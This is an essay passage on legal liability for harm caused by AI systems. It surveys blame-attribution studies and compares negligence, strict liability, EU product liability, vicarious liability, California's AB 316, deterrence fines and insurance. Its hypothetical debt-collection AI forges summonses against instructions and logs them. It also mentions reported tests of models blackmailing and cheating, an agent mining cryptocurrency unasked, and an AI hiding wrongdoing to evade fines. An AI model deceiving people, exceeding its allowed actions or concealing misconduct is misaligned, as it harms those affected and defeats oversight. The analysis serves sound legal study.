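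In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) rated each party's responsibility on a separate scale, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less. They analysed answers from 300 adults, each of whom read about a legal decision that went wrong. When the AI only organised documents, the human reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 out of 7. It fell to 4.44 when the AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could reject, and to 3.87 when the AI did most of the analysis. The AI's average rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The differences are large, but the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene as the AI's role grew. Participants may simply have thought, reasonably, that someone with less control is less responsible.

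Working beside an AI can also increase a person's share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and divided responsibility between the members on sliders from 0 to 100. They assigned a person 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a human (d = 0.24 to 0.71, a small to fairly large effect), even when they imagined being that person. One study also measured how autonomous the members seemed, and the AI's apparent lack of autonomy accounted for part of the difference.

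This result contradicts the other findings less than it seems to. Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI receives less blame than a human colleague would, but they didn't test whether it receives more than a simple tool. Their sliders also fixed the total, so raising one member's share automatically lowered the other's.

The experiment closest to the summons case is in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). In their story, an AI hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. The user's lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that blame moved to the AI, because the user did much less wrong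 in the second version. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the user's rating stayed at about 50.

Better evidence of fixed-sum thinking comes from a later study, in which Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. Adding a careless developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings while leaving the AI's almost unchanged, even though the user had now left the system unsupervised. These comparisons are across studies, so differences between the groups of participants could explain part of the change. Still, they suggest that a firm might be blamed less when more parties could be held responsible, whether or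 not one of them is a machine.

Wording alone seems to make little difference to how people judge the company. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice had put people in hospital. One version described the chatbot as an agent that "made an error", and the other described it as something the company had designed. On average, students rated the company's responsibility at 72 out of 100 in the first version and 69 in the second, the opposite of what we would expect if they were scapegoating the chatbot. A more complex statistical analysis showed less responsibility for the company when the chatbot was described as an agent (p = 0.036), but that is weak evidence given the averages.

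Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, measured responsibility in two ways. In one study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided the responsibility into shares that had to total 100 per cent. Some of them read that the AI was called "Tony", could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. Making the AI seem more human raised its share from 6 to 10 per cent and lowered the company's from 29 to 23 per cent (d = −0.34), though the result for the company was only just significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction only. In another study, 163 people rated each party separately from 1 to 7, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the company less. The more human AI again received more blame, but the company's rating rose slightly, from 5.6 to 6.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

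## What liability rules should do

If people blame a firm less when a machine can share the blame, the firm has a reason to leave its machines unsupervised. Liability rules can remove that reason without settling whether the machine deserves any blame. They only have to determine who pays for the harm, ideally someone who could have prevented it.

### What an excuse costs

Suppose the debt-collection firm would have to spend £50,000 a year to supervise its AI system. Without supervision, the system has a 10 per cent chance each year of doing debtors £1,000,000 of harm. Supervision cuts the chance to 2 per cent.

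If the firm has to pay for all the harm, its average yearly costs are:

- with supervision, £50,000 + 0.02 × £1,000,000 = £70,000
- without supervision, 0.10 × £1,000,000 = £100,000

So the firm supervises. Now suppose that a firm can sometimes escape liability by arguing that its system acted alone. This argument works only for unsupervised systems, because a firm that checks every letter can hardly deny its part in sending them. If the argument succeeds half the time, going without supervision costs the firm £50,000 on average, while supervising still costs £70,000. The firm therefore stops supervising and saves £20,000 a year, but the average harm to debtors rises from £20,000 to £100,000, and debtors bear half of that themselves.

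The firm does better without supervision once the defence succeeds in more than 30 per cent of cases. Giving supervised firms the same defence wouldn't solve the problem. If it succeeded half the time for everyone, a supervised firm would face costs of £60,000 and an unsupervised one £50,000.

Anything else that stops victims from collecting has a similar effect. Someone who has paid £80 in invented court costs may never find out, or may not think it worth suing. If debtors recover only half of their losses, the firm again compares £60,000 with £50,000 and stops supervising, even though it has no legal excuse. Abolishing a bad defence is therefore not enough. Debtors may also need a cheap way to sue together, or a regulator that can impose penalties on top of compensation.

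Real firms don't know these probabilities, and they care about their reputations as well as their legal bills. But a manager with no bad intentions who simply compared two budgets would cancel the supervision.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Supervision costs £50,000 and prevents £80,000 of harm on average, so going without it would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. A firm that supervises spends £50,000 and owes nothing if a forged summons still gets through. Under strict liability, the firm pays for harm however careful it was, so a firm that supervises spends £50,000 on supervision and an average of £20,000 on the remaining harm, or £70,000 in total. Supervising is cheaper than not supervising under either rule.

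The rules differ in who bears the remaining 2 per cent risk, and therefore in whether the firm uses the system. Suppose the system saves the firm £60,000 a year compared with human clerks who never forge anything. Under negligence the firm would use it and come out £10,000 ahead, even though supervision and the remaining harm together cost £70,000. Under strict liability it would keep the clerks. This is a good argument for strict liability where a lot of risk remains after everyone has been careful. The argument is weaker where most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Under strict liability, a charity that offers free AI advice to debtors would have to pay for its system's mistakes but couldn't charge for the good it does, so it might close the service.

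Negligence also requires a court to decide what reasonable care would have been in an industry where practice changes every few months. Krook points out that an English professional can usually answer a negligence claim by showing that a responsible body of professionals would have done the same, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. If the whole industry checks too little, a debtor would have to persuade the court that its practice is illogical.

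To compare the rules, it helps to follow one debtor. She believes the forged summons, becomes clinically depressed and loses three months' wages. The table shows who would have to compensate her. (Any invented court costs she paid are a separate matter. The firm would usually have to hand them back because she paid them by mistake, whether or not it did anything wrong.)

| Version | Negligence | Strict liability for deployers | EU product liability | Employer-style liability |
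|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the manager orders the forgery | The firm, because the manager acted deliberately | The firm | The developer, if a safe system would have refused | The firm |
| B: the manager lies to the system | The firm, because the manager acted deliberately | The firm | The developer, if a safe system would have seen through the lie | The firm |
| C: the manager sets a lawful target | Whichever company was careless, or nobody | The firm | The developer, if the system was defective | The firm |
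| D: the system defies its instructions | Whichever company was careless, or nobody | The firm | The developer, if the system was defective | The firm, unless the system counts as acting on its own account |

Versions A and B are easy because a human employee deceived the debtor on purpose, and an employer normally has to pay for that however the law treats machines. The choice of rule matters in versions C and D.

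### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or go into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive doesn't apply in England, so this example assumes that the firm and its debtors are in Ireland.

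Under the directive, a manufacturer pays for damage that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Software is a product, and the company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and in judging this a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. So in version D, the developer couldn't avoid liability just by saying that it had trained the system to do the opposite.

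Several provisions help claimants who can't see how the product works. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

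A developer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge, while the product was under its control, would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. This defence comes close to bringing back the excuse that the system surprised everyone. But developers have now published tests in which their models blackmailed people and cheated, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have discovered this general kind of danger. A developer might more easily argue that nobody could have discovered one unusual method of fraud.

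The directive's biggest limit is that it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the depressed debtor could claim, including for her lost wages. Purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself, so a debtor who had lost only money would get nothing under the directive. That excludes most of the victims in the summons case, and probably most victims of any AI system that commits fraud. Other rules in national law can still help them.

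The directive also does little to make the collection firm careful, because a business that merely uses a product isn't liable under it. The firm could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the system outside the developer's control and then put the modified version on the market or into service. Ordinary instructions and targets seem very unlikely to count as a substantial modification.

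### Treating the system like an employee

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare AI systems with agents such as employees and argue that people generally shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A firm that would have to pay for a clerk's forgery should also have to pay for a forgery by an AI system that replaces the clerk.

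The comparison needs adjusting, because vicarious liability normally starts with a wrong by the employee, and the law doesn't treat an AI system as able to commit one. A statute could instead make the firm liable whenever the same conduct by a human employee would have been wrongful. For wrongs that depend on knowledge, such as deceit, the court would still have to decide what knowledge to attribute to the system.

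Forbidding conduct doesn't usually protect an employer from liability for it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver broke his company's rule against obstructing rival buses and overturned one. The company had to pay because he was still trying to win passengers for it. The system in version D is in much the same position, because it breaks the firm's rules while collecting the firm's debts.

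However, an employer isn't vicariously liable if the employee was acting wholly on his own account, "on a frolic of his own", as a judge put it in *Joel v Morison* (1834). In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor put the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues online. The Supreme Court held that the supermarket wasn't liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business.

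An AI system might go on a frolic of its own. Krook describes an AI agent at Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had asked it to and its task didn't require it. If the collection system used debtors' card details to pay for something similar, the firm would argue that this had nothing to do with collecting debts, and might well win under the ordinary rule.

I think this exception should not apply to AI systems. The auditor's victims could at least sue the auditor, even if he had little money, but a debtor who loses her claim against the firm cannot sue the system. The exception would also most protect the firms whose systems had strayed furthest from their instructions. *Machines Without Principals* explains that humans and companies answer for a machine's wrongs because the machine is only their instrument, and suggests that fully autonomous machines may be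 quite different. That may be true of blame, but a firm that installs such a machine is still better placed than a stranger to bear the loss.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI, which includes deployers, from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section comes from AB 316, a bill that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, describes it as a rule for civil defendants, so it doesn't affect criminal trials.

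The rule was mainly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt was a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

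Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature then amended the bill to preserve other defences. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other "person or entity".

These exceptions would let the firm in version C argue that nobody could have foreseen a forgery, even though it couldn't argue that the system had acted autonomously. The evidence for the two arguments would be nearly the same. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, accepted that the bill doesn't make a claimant's case easier to prove. A debtor who sues for negligence must still show that the firm was careless.

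AB 316 is more useful where the claim doesn't depend on foresight. Under a strict liability rule, for example, the firm couldn't plead ignorance, so it would have more reason to argue that the machine did it. AB 316 should also discourage anyone from assigning part of the fault to the system, because the law treats it as neither a person nor an entity. But the firm can still blame the developer or the debtor, and some American mock jurors put more of the fault on the victim once they could no longer blame the AI.

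### Standards for agents without intentions

If AI systems lack intentions, rules that depend on intention could let the people who use these systems escape liability. Ayres and Balkin suggest that a court could either presume that a system intends the foreseeable results of what it does, or ignore intention and ask whether the people behind the system acted reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin apply the second approach to defamation. Suppose someone asks a language model to list the crimes a man has committed, and it invents some. American law protects speakers who get facts wrong about public figures unless they knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model knew or disregarded this. They would treat the model as a product and ask whether its developer chose the training data carefully, tested the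 model, filtered its output and kept it up to date. Someone who publishes the invented list would face the ordinary rules for human speakers, and under current conditions would have to take reasonable steps to check it first.

The main argument is that the law considers people's state of mind largely to protect human freedom. People who fear liability for honest mistakes may say too little. A machine has no freedom to protect, and fear of liability doesn't make it say less.

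The argument works well for compensation but not for serious crimes. Ayres and Balkin say that where the law requires a human to have acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely, it should hold the people behind an AI system to a standard of reasonableness. Applied to section 135 of the *County Courts Act 1984*, this would expose a careless manager to seven years in prison for an offence that a clerk commits only if they *know* the summons is false.

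*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) disputes the premise that AI systems have no legally relevant intentions. It cites experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed new strategies, and it proposes factors to help courts decide when to treat a system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. In version C, this could help a debtor who sued the firm for deceit. A court might find that the system forged the summons in order to deceive her, and attribute that intention to the firm for the purpose of compensating her.

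For ordinary compensation, I think Ayres and Balkin's approach is better because it requires less evidence about how the AI system works internally. Gervais and Nay's approach could be useful where the law distinguishes between an accident and a deliberate wrong, such as when it awards extra damages.

### Making a machine count the cost

In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor argue that when nobody is guilty of an AI system's intentional crime, the problem is a lack of deterrence. They suggest deterring the machine itself. They don't think criminal law has failed in such cases, because no guilty party has escaped.

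Their example is an AI trader that can either manipulate a market or trade honestly. Manipulation brings in 10 units, or 8 if someone detects it and the trader's reputation suffers. The chance of detection is 20 per cent, so on average manipulation is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. Honest trading brings in 2. A machine that maximizes only its user's profit will therefore manipulate the market.

Now suppose detected manipulation carries a fine of 100. The average payoff from manipulation falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (8 − 100) = −10.4, and the machine trades honestly. Any fine above 38 would be enough, because a 20 per cent chance of paying 38 costs 7.6 on average, which equals the advantage manipulation had over honest trading.

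Economists have long recommended treating human criminals like this. Two common objections are that people are bad at calculating such risks and that it is wrong to use a person merely to deter others. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to a machine that calculates well and has no moral rights. They would keep these fines separate from criminal law, which should still convict only those who deserve blame.

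The proposal depends on the system giving the fine the right weight. This is easier to arrange for a trading program with an explicit measure of profit than for a language model, which may contain information about a fine that doesn't affect its behaviour. The system must also assign a high enough probability to detection. If it can reduce the chance of detection to 5 per cent, manipulation is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (8 − 100) = 4.9 even with the fine, which again beats honest trading. This sort of fine would fail to deter a system like the one in version D, which logged its forgeries as reminders, and might even lead it to hide them better.

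Developers can also build a system that treats the law as a set of fixed limits. Nerantzi and Sartor discuss this option but see advantages in using one mechanism for both profit and compliance. They also point out that civil law sometimes allows people to break a contract and pay compensation when that is better overall. That is a fair point about contracts, but a collection firm's system doesn't need to weigh the profit from forging a summons against the fine. For forgery, a fixed prohibition is better, backed by checks on whether the system obeys it.

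In practice the user would pay the fine, so the scheme still works partly by giving people a reason to choose and build their systems carefully. In a related project at the Max Planck Institute, the only candidates for punishment are people who fail to build such a mechanism into their AI agents or who delegate to them carelessly.

### New offences for users and developers

Krook would close more of the gap with new offences. Users would be guilty if they knowingly bypassed a system's safety guardrails, and they would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would face strict liability offences for systemic risks, meaning harms on the scale of a whole society or economy.

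The bypassing offence fits version B, where the manager lies to the system to avoid a likely refusal. Krook admits that it could also apply to researchers who bypass guardrails to find weaknesses. Parliament could limit the offence to people who intend to commit a further crime, but the law against attempts would already cover many of them.

Strict criminal liability for users is harder to defend. Krook compares the user with the keeper of an animal under the *Animals Act 1971*. Under that Act, the keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does however careful he was, while the keeper of a dog generally pays only if he knew that it was dangerous in the relevant way. By this analogy, the collection system is like an ordinary dog until the first complaint, and like a dog known to be dangerous after it. The analogy seems about right, but the Act deals with compensation, so it is a much better model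 for making the manager's firm pay than for convicting the manager.

The proposal for developers borrows from chemical manufacturing, where strict liability encourages companies to prevent leaks. Krook concedes that researchers have been trying for years, without success, to stop people from bypassing guardrails. If even the best precautions sometimes fail, courts applying a strict liability offence would convict careful developers along with careless ones.

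An Australian idea that Krook discusses looks more promising because it at least requires fault. Courts would find a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices, so nobody would have to identify a guilty director. Suppose the firm set high targets, paid bonuses on the money collected and chose not to have anyone read the letters. Perhaps no single employee knew enough to be reckless, but the way the company arranged its work could still be reckless.

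Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, considers an offence of releasing a system that can learn without limit and lacks adequate safeguards. The offence would punish creating the danger, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a particular decision caused a particular harm. But it might discourage useful systems, and it would extend criminal law further than its role as a last resort allows. The alternative is to permit some risk, as the law does with cars, and accept that nobody is guilty when harm occurs despite proper care. Sachoulidou favours regulation overall, but thinks it better to admit a gap in criminal responsibility than to convict people on an oversimplified account of causation.

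### Funds and insurance

Making somebody liable doesn't help the debtors if that person can't pay. Someone who can't pay the full damages also has less incentive to take care. Suppose the collection firm has only £300,000. It can't lose more than that, so going without supervision costs it 0.10 × £300,000 = £30,000 on average, while supervising costs £50,000 + 0.02 × £300,000 = £56,000. The firm therefore stops supervising, even though it is liable for everything.

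One remedy is to attach money to the system. *Operational Agency* mentions a Roman law precedent. A slave wasn't a legal person, but a master could give him a fund called a *peculium* to manage. If the slave made a deal on the master's orders, the master was liable for the full amount. If the slave made it as part of managing the fund, the master was liable only up to the fund's value.

If this rule were applied to AI, the firm would be fully liable in versions A and B, where the manager deliberately used the system to cheat people. In versions C and D, its liability would be limited to the size of the fund. This fits the moral difference between the cases quite well, but it creates two problems.

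The fund might be too small. In the example, the firm has a reason to supervise only if it stands to lose more than £625,000, because at that amount supervision saves the £50,000 it costs. The cap would also reward managers for setting vague goals, which already make people more willing to cheat through a machine, as Köbis and colleagues found.

The Roman limit also applied mainly to people who had chosen to do business with the slave and could ask about the fund first. If a slave injured or robbed someone, the master had to pay or hand over the slave. Debtors don't choose to deal with a collection system, and a copy of it would be little use to them. They need a fund big enough to cover the likely harm, and a firm that is fully liable for any harm the fund doesn't cover.

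Compulsory insurance would be a simpler way to guarantee the money. An insurer that covered the whole £1,000,000 would have to charge at least £20,000 a year if the firm supervised the system and £100,000 if it didn't. The firm would then have the right incentive again, as long as the insurer could check whether anyone was supervising. If the insurer charged every firm the same, each could save £50,000 by stopping supervision and leave the others to share the cost of the added risk.

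Britain already does something similar for self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer generally pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever else was responsible. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the software was at fault. The EU directive also allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims when nobody is liable under it or the liable companies are insolvent.

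But a fund can't answer questions or change how a system works. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace these people. On this view, whether an AI system becomes a legal person matters less than whether there is a human the law can reach. The owner of an AI fund or insurance policy should therefore have to name a human who can stop the system.

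### Dividing the bill between developer and deployer

The firm can make forgery less likely by checking letters, and the developer can do so by changing the training. Suppose the firm already checks letters, and the developer could reduce the remaining risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by spending £5,000. That would prevent £10,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing.

If only the firm pays for harm, the developer has a reason to spend money on safety only if the firm will pay more for a safer system. A large bank might be able to test systems and bargain over them, but a small collection firm probably can't. If only the developer pays, the firm has no financial reason to spend £50,000 on supervision. The EU directive has this weakness unless a national rule also makes the deployer liable.

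A better rule would let the debtor recover her whole loss from either company and leave the companies to divide it afterwards. Ayres and Balkin would make each company's duty depend on its role, which is a sensible way to divide the loss. The developer should bear more if the system had a general tendency to deceive people, and the firm should bear more if it ignored complaints or removed a safeguard. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that greater autonomy makes the developer more likely to be liable. This fits the approach, since the developer then makes more of the relevant choices.

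The division could be expensive to litigate, and developers will try to settle it in advance through their licence terms. A contract that makes a small customer pay all the damages would remove the developer's incentive. The EU directive stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, and the developer still owes her the same amount if a third party, such as the manager, also contributed to the harm. The directive mostly leaves claims between companies to national law.

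Developers may also argue that a deceitful user broke the chain of causation. Krook would allow this defence only when the user made a sophisticated attempt to bypass the system's guardrails. The developer would have to identify the user and prove the bypass, and perhaps also show that its safeguards were sufficient. In version B, the manager merely told the system that the summonses were genuine. A developer selling software to debt collectors should expect some users to tell that lie, so the defence should fail if the system accepted it without any check.

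### Compensation without a conviction

The firm should have to compensate the debtor even if nobody is convicted, though some people will feel that a large payment without a conviction lets it buy its way out. She needs the money whether she was the victim of a crime or an accident, and she shouldn't have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what a manager knew before she gets it. The manager's guilt depends on what he knew and intended, not on her need for money.

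Keeping strict liability separate from criminal liability also protects both. If victims could get compensation only after a conviction, judges would face pressure to find that a firm had acted knowingly when it had only been careless. Courts might become reluctant to let debtors win if every strict liability claim implied that the firm was a criminal.

Compensation alone can still leave a firm with a profit, though. Suppose forged summonses frighten debtors into paying £300,000 in invented court costs, and only a tenth of them ask for their money back. The firm repays £30,000 and keeps £270,000. Taking away the whole gain and adding a penalty would remove the incentive, without a false finding that the manager had forged a document. A regulator could also withdraw the firm's licence to collect debts.

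If lawmakers want a crime that fits version C, they should define it by what the firm itself did wrong. One model is the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which makes a large organisation guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. An AI system isn't a person who can commit fraud, so the offence doesn't cover the system's forgery, but Parliament could extend it to conduct that would be fraud if an employee had done it. Neither firm would then be convicted of forgery, but the firm in version C would be guilty of the extended offence if it had let the system send court papers to hundreds of people with nobody checking, and the firm in version D would have a defence if it had backed its prohibition with reasonable checks.
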